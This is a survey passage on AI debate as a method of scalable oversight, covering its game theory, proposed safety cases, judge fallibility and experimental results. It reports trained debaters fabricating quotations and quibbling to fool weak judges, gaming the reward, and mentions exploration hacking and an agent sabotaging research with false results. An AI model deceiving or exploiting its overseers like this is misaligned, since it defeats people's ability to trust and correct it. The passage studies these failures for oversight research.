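Alice ended up more honest than Bob. When the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and he often did at first, but rarely by the end, because he gained only when Alice lost. He learned to point out real gaps in her reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

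With no word limit, Bob won almost every debate by quibbling at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. The limits they chose kept the game balanced but also prevented Bob from explaining a subtle error in detail. In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded him for it, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

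The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its replies to fifty words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, though she also became more aggressive. In a concurrent experiment with a different model, the solver's accuracy improved but the critic exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the experiment's mathematics problems were too easy to leave much room for honest improvement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing such exploitation as an open problem.

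One result counts against Demski's hope that training will find honest moves first. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, accuracy on new problems fell much more for the model that learned from correct answers than for the one that learned from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that fools the judge on one problem may work on the others too, which would make it easy for training to find.

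Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims, should in theory be harder to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers could train it with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, and could tell from Alice's average score whether training had succeeded. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) reports the first complete attempt to train it, on reasoning tasks over long texts with checkable answers. The rewards matched the theory, but the agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives at equilibrium do not reliably make that equilibrium learnable by gradient-based training.

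This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that Bob plays well and has more computing power than Alice, but it makes Alice's score a less useful signal. A low score would reveal a collapse, but a high one could mean either that she is honest or that Bob is too weak to catch her.

### From equilibrium to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They make four claims:

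1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At every such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many wrong answers.

To show that training reaches the honest equilibrium, developers must first show that an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. The published bound for prover-estimator debate supports this only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time.

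Developers must then show that training has settled. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. Kenton and colleagues' cross-play test adds similar evidence. But training has also settled in Lechner and colleagues' example, where Bob is agreeable and Alice is wrong, so developers must also show that no better strategy exists. The evidence for this is weak, because the algorithms that quickly solve games need them to be small enough to write out as a table, and debate is far too large for that. Guan and Hou's results also suggest that ordinary training can end up somewhere other than the equilibrium.

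Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward and reinforce. They propose several checks but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. In one check, developers keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob to beat her. If her reward falls, she was not at an equilibrium. This would catch the mistaken Alice in Lechner and colleagues' example, who isn't hiding anything, because Bob would soon learn to contradict her. It would not catch liars in the dishonest equilibrium of Demski's game, where Bob gains nothing by exposing a lie if Alice can answer with another.

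The claim that every equilibrium is honest therefore has to come from a theorem about the particular protocol, showing that the agent's answers closely match those of an impossibly long procedure in which people judge every branch of the argument. Buhl and colleagues also need this procedure to give mostly true answers, which depends on the judges. They expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues' bound allows errors to fall wherever they matter most, so it doesn't rule out that sparse random errors average out. It does suggest that systematic errors can do far more damage than their number implies. If *d* is 20, wrong verdicts in 1% of rounds could lead to wrong answers in roughly 20%. The judge's signal may also be unreliable from the start. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal,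 2026) found that, with untrained debaters, a critic improved the judge's verdicts for only three of five pairs of models.

Continued training is supposed to stop the agent from drifting once it is in use, but this works only while the judge's rewards still track the truth. In the DeepMind experiment, further training without Bob made Alice less accurate, and in deployment nobody would have had the correct answers needed to notice. With Bob, her accuracy held for the rest of the run, but the problems were mathematical and had definite answers. Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch yet allows developers to make a strong safety argument.

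## What the judge contributes: truth or only what survives argument

A safety case built on debate has to assume that the judges are mostly right, because no theorem about the game can establish that they are. The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but developers already have a judge, and optimal play in front of her solves whatever problem her verdicts define. The debate formula gives an equilibrium answer for any judge, including one who gets everything wrong.

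Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes judges "limited but free of error". Later protocols share this feature. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), formal analyses of debate treat people's judgments "as defining what is correct".

### A judge who believes that 9 is prime

In the debate about the primes below 16, Alice counts the primes in smaller and smaller ranges until the judge has only one number left to check. Suppose the judge is reliable except that she firmly believes 9 is prime.

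| Range | Primes in it | Numbers in it that this judge calls prime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

If Alice claims six and counts honestly, she gives the numbers in the middle column and loses when Bob steers her to 9. Splitting the total differently doesn't help, for the same reason that it doesn't help her when she claims seven before an accurate judge. With this judge, Alice can't lose if she claims seven and follows the right-hand column, so the equilibrium answer is seven.

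The false belief changes some answers and not others. The equilibrium answer to whether there are more than four primes below 16 is still "yes", but the answer to whether the number of primes below 16 is odd changes from "no" to "yes".

Two false beliefs can even cancel out. Suppose the judge believes that 9 is prime and that 7 is not. She still counts six primes from 0 to 15, so the equilibrium answer is six, which is correct. But Alice can defend it only by falsely claiming that there are three primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. If she gave the true counts, four and two, Bob could steer the debate to 7 or 9 and win. Training with this judge would reward Alice for defending a true answer dishonestly.

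### Errors that an argument can correct

Now suppose the rules allow one more statement when the debaters reach a single number. If Alice claimed six, she can say that 3 × 3 = 9 when the debate reaches 9. A judge who knows what a prime is and can multiply will then change her mind, and the equilibrium answer goes back to six.

The extra statement works because the judge's belief about 9 conflicts with things she believes more firmly, which makes her error correctable. It would be uncorrectable if she thought that any multiplication a debater showed her must contain a trick, because nothing Alice could say would change her mind. In the notation of the debate formula, H(9) = 1 because she wrongly accepts "9 is prime" when she hears no argument. The error is correctable if some statement *x* makes H(9, *x*, *y*) = 0 for every reply *y*, a debater can find *x*, and the debate is long enough to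 include it. The same error may therefore be correctable in a long debate but not in a short one.

A judge who changes her mind too easily is no better. If she accepted any multiplication without checking it, a debater could get her to reject 13 by saying that 3 × 5 = 13. If the debate allowed only one extra statement, the opponent could not reply, so a debater could do the same for every prime and the equilibrium answer would be zero.

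The extra statement also reduces the skill that the judge needs. Under the original rules, she has to test a number for primality by herself. Now the debater who denies that the number is prime can name two smaller numbers, and she only has to multiply them. If he can't name any, she accepts that the number is prime. (For very large numbers, this requires a debater who can find the factors.)

### Superassertible answers

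With the original rules and the first judge, "seven" survives every argument the game allows. The philosopher Crispin Wright coined the word "superassertible" for statements that survive in a much stronger sense. By his definition, which Hoffmann quotes in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, a statement is superassertible if somebody has, or could get, a warrant for it that would hold up however closely people examined its pedigree and however much they later learned.

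A warrant is a good enough reason to assert something, and its pedigree is where it came from. Ordinary warrant can be gained and lost. In Hoffmann's example, people in 1050 may have had warrant for saying that the sun goes round the earth. Truth doesn't change when the evidence does, so warrant at a particular time can't be the same thing as truth. Superassertibility removes this difference by requiring that the warrant last, so that nothing anyone could learn later would undo it. It starts from information that somebody can actually get, rather than from the ideal conditions in Putnam's account.

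"There are seven primes below 16" is not superassertible, even if a judge accepts it because she once saw 9 listed as prime in a misprinted table. Tracing her belief to its source would reveal the misprint, and arranging nine pebbles in three rows of three would show that 9 is not prime. But neither discovery can affect a debate that ends before anyone mentions it. An equilibrium answer has survived only the objections that the debaters could find, that fit into the debate, and that this judge was willing to accept.

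Superassertibility coincides with truth only if every superassertible statement is true and every true statement is superassertible. So no falsehood can have evidence in its favour that nothing would ever undermine, and every truth must leave evidence that somebody could find.

To challenge the idea that superassertible statements must be true, the philosopher Terence Horgan imagined a brain in a vat that receives only false experiences. No information it could get would undermine its false beliefs. Hoffmann is wary of this case because it is unclear whether such a brain could have those beliefs. He prefers cases in which something is true but nobody could ever get the evidence for it. One, from Putnam, is an extraterrestrial who lived at a place and time that nobody can reach. Another is the kind and amount of matter inside a black hole. Hoffmann's third case, a particle's exact position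 and momentum, is weaker because on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics a particle doesn't have both at once.

Wright tried to prove that it is superassertible that *P* if and only if *P*. Smith objects in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema* that the proof needs a premise Wright has not properly motivated. Edwards (1996) points out in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility* that many tests are not "sure fire" even in ideal conditions. Suppose a thousand tosses give someone good reason to think that a coin is fair. The next thousand could all come up heads by chance, and she would then lose her warrant even though the coin is fair. If a warrant has to survive every batch of evidence that could turn up, hardly any claim about chances is superassertible.

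Defenders of Wright can reply that examples like the black hole assume that truth can go beyond the evidence. Hoffmann answers with a case from James Van Cleve, in which someone who defines truth as whatever her favourite oracle says could dismiss every counterexample in the same way. Anyone who defines truth as the equilibrium answer before a certain judge could do so too, and would never have a reason to replace the judge.

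Wright proposed superassertibility as an account of truth for some subjects and not for others. Whether a joke is funny may depend only on whether people would go on finding it funny, however much they heard and thought about it. Where to go on holiday is a different kind of question, because a traveller can be wrong about what she will enjoy. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest measuring the error in a restaurant recommendation by how dissatisfied the diner would be. She can only estimate this by comparing menus.

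In *Truth*, Wright (1998) defends the common-sense view that, for ordinary facts, a proposition's truth generally depends on things that are not propositions. If someone puts a coffee cup on his desk, "there is no cup on the desk" becomes false, though the proposition hasn't changed. Coherence theories instead hold that a proposition is true if it belongs to a suitable system of propositions. A judge who hears only statements can test only whether they fit with one another and with what she already believes. Moving the cup will change her verdict only if she hears about it.

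### Peirce's four methods

In 1877, Peirce distinguished four methods of settling belief. The first two columns of this table give Legg's summary of them, and the third gives the kind of debate closest to each.

| Method | How people settle a belief | Closest kind of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenacity | They refuse to consider contrary evidence | The judge sides with whoever agrees with her at the start |
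| Authority | They accept what an institution tells them | The judge sides with whoever cites the more prestigious source |
| A priori | They choose the beliefs that seem most coherent or elegant | The judge hears arguments but sees no evidence |
| Science | They try to make their beliefs fit things that don't depend on those beliefs | The debaters show the judge evidence that they can't fake |

Peirce preferred the method of science, which rests on the hypothesis that there are real things whose properties don't depend on our opinions. It also holds that anyone with enough experience of them who reasons enough about them will reach the same conclusion. He might persuade himself and everyone who had seen the inkstand on his table that it was an optical illusion, but he thought that cameras, scales and new witnesses would eventually "force its recognition upon the world".

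Any judge is an authority for debaters in training, because they are rewarded only for satisfying her. Debate comes closer to science only if something outside the debate can change her verdict. Nothing outside the debate about primes can do this, which does not matter because arithmetic doesn't require observation. But if the question is whether an inkstand is on a table, a debater who lies consistently may sound as coherent as one who tells the truth.

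In a debate, a verified quotation establishes only what its source says. If a newspaper wrongly reported that the inkstand had gone, an accurate quotation from it would support the falsehood. A photograph of the table or a new measurement is more direct evidence about the inkstand, provided the debaters can't alter it. But the debaters still choose what to photograph, and they are trying to win.

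Peirce's method also relies on a community, where new witnesses can correct old ones. If a single judge misreads the photograph, only the debaters can correct her, and the one who benefits from her mistake won't correct her.

### A judge who learns from revealed facts

Kovařík and Carey built a simple model of a debate in which the judge does see facts. They represent the world as an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Each question is about some quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on these features. Each debater names an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for how the world might be and updates them correctly, except that she ignores the debaters' reasons for showing her some features and not others. A debater's score depends on how much closer his answer is to her final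 estimate than his opponent's is.

The judge can check one feature herself, which is enough to deter lying because the opponent would point out a false claim and she could check it. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider only debates in which everything the debaters reveal is true.

Each debater can reveal N features. If the answer depends on N or fewer, only the correct answer is optimal, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

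Suppose a trip is possible only if four conditions are met, and each debater can reveal three facts. The judge thinks each condition has a 1% chance of being met. In fact all four are. The debater who says the trip is possible can show that three of them are met, while his opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the trip a 1% chance, so the best answer for both debaters is 1%, although the right answer is 100%.

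Other questions keep the judge undecided until the end. If she has to say whether an odd number of seven people voted yes, and she thinks each was equally likely to vote yes or no, her estimate stays at 50% until she knows all seven votes. If each debater can reveal only six, either can keep her at 50% by revealing none. But if she thought that hardly anyone voted yes, she would be confident after every statement and change sides each time she learned of another yes vote, so whoever spoke last would have a large advantage.

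Debaters can also stall. One might mention an unlikely problem, such as an expired passport, and the other would have to use a turn to explain that a new one has arrived. The judge's estimate would then be back where it was, but there would be less time left to show her the facts that matter.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of speaking matters. If the judge would finish at 30% when one debater speaks last and at 70% when the other does, at least one optimal answer must be off by 20 percentage points or more. But passing the check proves little, since in the trip example the judge ends up at 1% whoever speaks last.

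The model gives better results when each fact is independent evidence. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a medicine works. Ten facts each double the odds in its favour, and two others each cut them to a quarter. Together, the twelve facts make the odds 64 to 1 (2¹⁰ divided by 16), or about 98%. Each debater reveals the strongest facts on his own side first.

| Facts each debater can reveal | Odds that the medicine works | Judge's estimate |
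|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Each length of debate has only one optimal answer, but short debates favour the side with the strongest single facts. In this example, the debate gives a worse answer when each side presents two facts than when each presents one. The judge can sometimes stop early, though. Each side leads with its strongest facts, so she knows that any it hasn't yet shown are no stronger than the last one it showed.

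Kovařík and Carey leave judges with inaccurate starting probabilities to future work, but the same arithmetic shows their effect. If the judge began at odds of 64 to 1 against the medicine when she should have begun at even odds, she would finish at even odds after seeing all twelve facts, still off by a factor of 64. In the trip example, her starting probabilities stop mattering once she has seen that all four conditions are met. But if she misunderstands what the facts imply, for example because she wrongly thinks that a trip needs a fifth condition, no revealed feature will correct her. The model assumes that she never makes this kind of mistake.

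The model also leaves out the general claims that make short debates powerful. In the debate about primes, four splits were enough because Alice's total committed her to a count for each half. If the debaters could only reveal whether individual numbers were prime, one of them would have to reveal all sixteen to be sure of the total. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are critical to debate's success, so their model probably makes debate look weaker than it is.

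### Debaters who want the truth

Lechner and colleagues suggested that cooperating debaters might learn better than opponents. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) studies debaters who want the truth but dislike changing their minds. The model has no judge, only two debaters with opinions on a few propositions. Three propositions allow eight combinations of opinions, one of which is entirely true.

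An argument of the form "*p*, therefore *q*" rules out two of the eight combinations, those in which *p* is true and *q* is false. A debater whose combination is ruled out moves to the remaining combination that requires the fewest changes. At the end, each debater gains *w* points for every true belief and loses one point for each time they changed their mind about a proposition.

If *w* is low, the debaters do best by refusing to debate, and on average half of their beliefs are true, which is no better than chance. If *w* is high and debates are short, both debaters look for arguments that refute their own positions, which is the quickest way to the truth. In longer debates, one debater does this while the other argues in a way that requires fewer changes of mind, and so benefits from the first one's work.

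In a narrow range of *w*, between the values where the debaters refuse to debate and those where they debate fully, they become less accurate as they care more about truth. No fixed pair of strategies is stable in this range, so the debaters choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Alice must mix her strategies so that Bob is indifferent between his options. If Bob cares more about truth, the options that bring him closer to it become more attractive, and Alice has to thwart him more often to make him indifferent again. The result seems fragile as a prediction about people, who rarely calculate such mixtures, but it shows that wanting the truth doesn't guarantee that debaters will reach it.

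In the basic version of the model, debaters use only valid arguments, which Handfield and colleagues define as arguments that never rule out the true combination, so debate makes progress by assumption. When they let debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, the true combination could be ruled out permanently. Strategies that kept producing new arguments were the most accurate when there were no errors, but in long debates with errors, strategies that could end in a stalemate did better. A debate with a fixed judge and no new evidence has the same problem, since more argument gives the debaters more chances to mislead her without adding an independent way to correct the error.

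AI debaters have no natural reluctance to change their answers, but Irving and colleagues' debate rules create an incentive against it, because a debater who switches to a better answer halfway through loses.

### Questions that a debate can't settle

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a coin landed heads, and the judge never sees the coin. If she has to choose heads or tails, she can only guess, so both answers win half the time. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium, and training gives the debaters no reason to be honest. In practice, her guesses won't be perfectly random, and if she slightly prefers confident speakers, the debaters will learn to sound confident.

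Irving and colleagues' rule of rewarding justified pleas of ignorance helps here. Alice can say that this debate can't establish how the coin landed. If Bob has a photograph of the coin that he couldn't have faked, he shows it and wins. If he has no evidence, Alice wins, so admitting ignorance beats answering either "heads" or "tails" when there is no evidence.

If both debaters saw the coin, Alice can't honestly say that nobody knows how it landed, but she can still say that the judge can't find out from the debate. Developers would then learn less than the system knows, but they would not train it to make claims the judge can't check.

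The rule also covers comparisons. If asked for the best holiday, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that she can't counter with an advantage of Alaska the judge considers incomparable. The judge decides what is incomparable, so her errors affect this rule too. A judge who firmly believes that 9 is prime will reject a justified plea whenever that false belief seems to settle the question.

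Zhang and colleagues make rejection the default for unsettled questions. In their protocol, a person questions a single AI system about a claim and checks some of its answers. She rejects the claim if any check fails, accepts it once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if she runs out of time first. Rejecting a claim because time ran out means only that she has no good grounds for accepting it, not that it is false.

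### Belief bias

People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers.

Irving and colleagues worry that Alice could open with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since a debate follows only one line of argument, there may be no time to convince the judge of that premise. They ask in particular whether debate could persuade people to give up mistaken moral views, and suggest testing debate on questions where people who answer alone tend to be biased.

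Earlier psychological research suggests several possible remedies for belief bias. In 1997, Stanovich and West found that measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to it, so developers might use such tests to choose judges. In another study, people who were good at thinking of alternative versions of the premises were less biased. Instructions may also help, because people score higher on science tests when they are asked what scientists know instead of what they themselves believe. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and one found no effect.

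Another proposal is to take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This corrects individual mistakes if most people would judge the question correctly. But if 60% of possible judges share a fixed false belief about it, a single judge will be right 40% of the time, a panel of three 35%, and a panel of 25 about 15%.

Debaters will also learn to exploit or reduce the judge's biases, depending on which helps them win. Irving and colleagues expect this to improve debate if reducing belief bias is easier than increasing it, and to harm it otherwise.

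### How competent the judge has to be

Irving and colleagues take hope from their PSPACE theorem. They infer that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve in practice. The question is whether people are above that threshold.

The debate about primes gives some support to this idea. A judge who can't test whether a number is prime can still judge the debate if she can multiply and the debaters have one more statement. If she can't multiply either, a debater can lay out pebbles in rows for her to count. As long as she reliably gets some simple kind of question right, debaters may be able to reduce harder questions to it.

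The judge may not even need to understand the subject. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters argue about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. They agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them, Alice, denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still see that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

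Other subjects may require a way of reasoning that the judge doesn't have. A judge who doesn't understand probability can't combine ten weak pieces of evidence correctly, and a debater would have to convince her that probability is sound before using it. Irving and colleagues admit that this might be impossible. If so, her error would be permanent and would affect every question that depends on weighing evidence.

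Zhang and colleagues allow the human checker to make occasional mistakes and derive limits on the chance that she will accept a false claim or reject a true one. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether an AI system's schedule has a conflict, and she checks randomly chosen requirements. Suppose there are ten requirements and she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule that breaks one of them. In the worst case, all her mistakes with a bad schedule occur when she checks the broken requirement, and every mistake with a good schedule makes her reject it.

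| Checks that she gets wrong | Checks she needs | Chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 32 | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5% |

More checks make the judge less likely to accept a bad schedule, but they also give her more chances to reject a good one by mistake. If she is wrong once in 20 checks and makes many of them, she may reject nearly every good schedule.

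If the judge gets one check in ten wrong, and it is always the check on the broken requirement, no number of checks will expose the conflict. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over the ten requirements, she would soon find it. So how competent a judge has to be depends on where her mistakes fall as well as how many she makes, and belief bias tends to make her repeat the same mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge confidently, since developers could then avoid relying on debate for them. But a judge with a fixed false belief will often be confident, so developers can't identify these questions just by asking her how sure she is.

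## Experiments on whether the true answer wins

Researchers can measure how often a judge goes wrong only on questions whose answers they already know, but developers want debate for questions that the judge can't answer. In most experiments, researchers therefore hide something from the judge, such as a picture or a story, and show it to the debaters. They then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with her accuracy when she answers alone. Many also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half of the time.

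These experiments usually assign the debaters' sides too, so the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the true answer wins. Debaters who chose their own answers might give true answers more or less often than this. It matters whether the judge's mistakes are random or fall on the same questions every time. Suppose she is right in 84% of debates. If she has an 84% chance of being right about every question, debaters will win most often by always giving the true answer, and every equilibrium answer will be true. If she is always right about 84% of the questions and always wrong about the others, debaters will learn to give false answers to those 16%. It also matters how well the debaters argue, and none of the debaters in these experiments had trained at the debate game itself.

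### A game with handwritten digits

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, came closest to optimal play. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, using only six bright pixels chosen at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs had access to the whole image. One defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel until the judge had six. The program whose digit the judge then rated higher won.

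Neither program learned from playing. Before each move, a program tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would rule at the end of each. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a loss for the honest program if the liar won any of these games. The honest program still won on 88.9% of the images. When the judge saw four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2% if the pixels were random and 85.2% if the debaters chose them.

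These results depend on making the liar name its digit at the start. When the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Alice's commitment to a total played the same role in the debate about primes. Moving last also helped the honest program a little. With six pixels and a committed liar, it won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

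The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread across many digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels, which kept an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. Under that rule, debaters free to choose their digits would have learned to claim 8 for many of the 5s. Changing the rule would fix this problem without a better judge.

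They also played the cat-and-dog game with people, informally, and found it extremely difficult to lie. They left formal trials to others.

### Stories that the judge can't read

Later researchers mostly used QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions. They picked the hard questions, which most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text and everybody gets right with unlimited time. In the first attempts, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and then two-turn debates, with people as debaters and judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that neither kind made the judges significantly more accurate.

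Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debating team. Debaters read a science-fiction story, and the judge saw only what they wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The judge gave her probabilities after every round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed about 3.5% of the story.

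The judges were right in 84% of these debates and 74% of the consultancies. The researchers put the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were arguable. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference in accuracy disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and kept repeating the same passages. Under the scoring rule, which also penalized misplaced confidence, the average judge would have scored higher by answering "50%" at the start than by judging a debate between two copies of GPT-4.

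Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen arguments, and another model, which hadn't read the story, picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, again with verified quotations and assigned sides. Both people and language models judged the debates.

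| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | With a consultant | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The finding that AI debaters don't help no longer holds for this task. AI judges still scored well below the 92.5% of a model that could read the story, as the debaters could.

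The quotations accounted for much of the judge's accuracy. The AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. In this experiment, the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and they count the 2022 failures as evidence of this. Some of the gain seems to come from debaters finding the right sentence for a judge who can't search the passage. That is useful, but a quotation can settle a question without either debater having to refute a lie.

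### Tasks that the judge can see in full

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these gains carry over to other tasks. On nine sets of questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judges, three weaker models and a copy of itself. In three of the sets, the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. On those sets, every judge except the weakest again did better with debate than when answering alone, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves.

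In the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the results were mixed. On the five sets without images, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was more accurate alone than after a debate. GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate after a debate, and debate made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after a debate between two copies of itself. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images.

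Debate beat consultancy on these tasks too, but Kenton and colleagues admit that a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half of the time is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Sudhir and colleagues also criticised this baseline. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately analysed the cases where the consultant or one of the debaters was defending the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. The judge was about equally likely to believe such a consultant whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better than in consultancy at noticing when the model was wrong, though slightly worse at recognising when it was right. This setup is closer to the real game, in which debaters choose their answers, but the opponent still had to take the other side.

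In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiment, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Neither of the first two models had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The researchers scored each judge by averaging how well it recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones.

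| Model that solves and criticises | Judge | Task | Gain over a consultant, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

(The last two differences are well within chance. With a simpler prompt, the third fell to 7.3.)

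The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones. These judges also did much less checking of their own after reading the critic's objection, which they summarised as if it were testimony.

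These gains qualify the disappointing results of 2024, because they show that a weak judge can benefit even when it sees everything. But Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, not with the judge's own answers, and five pairs are too few to establish their rule about when debate helps. Their tasks also have answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues reported similarly uneven results when a single model was questioned. On very hard exam questions, answers that a second model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

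A weak judge may do better if the advisers don't compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers resolve their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. One explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer than to follow two sophisticated opposing arguments. But she gets no warning when both advisers are wrong.

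### Unfamiliar and contested facts

In the story experiments, the judge started with no opinion because they hadn't read the story, but people often have views about public disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. The human judges differed in their prior beliefs. The researchers concluded in favour of debate, and also tried AI judges on claims about climate.

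*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment from 2026, with 507 human judges and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief about the topic. For example, a judge who believes that no supersonic aircraft ever existed will probably think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one before and after a single debate, which had three turns a side of at most 100 words each.

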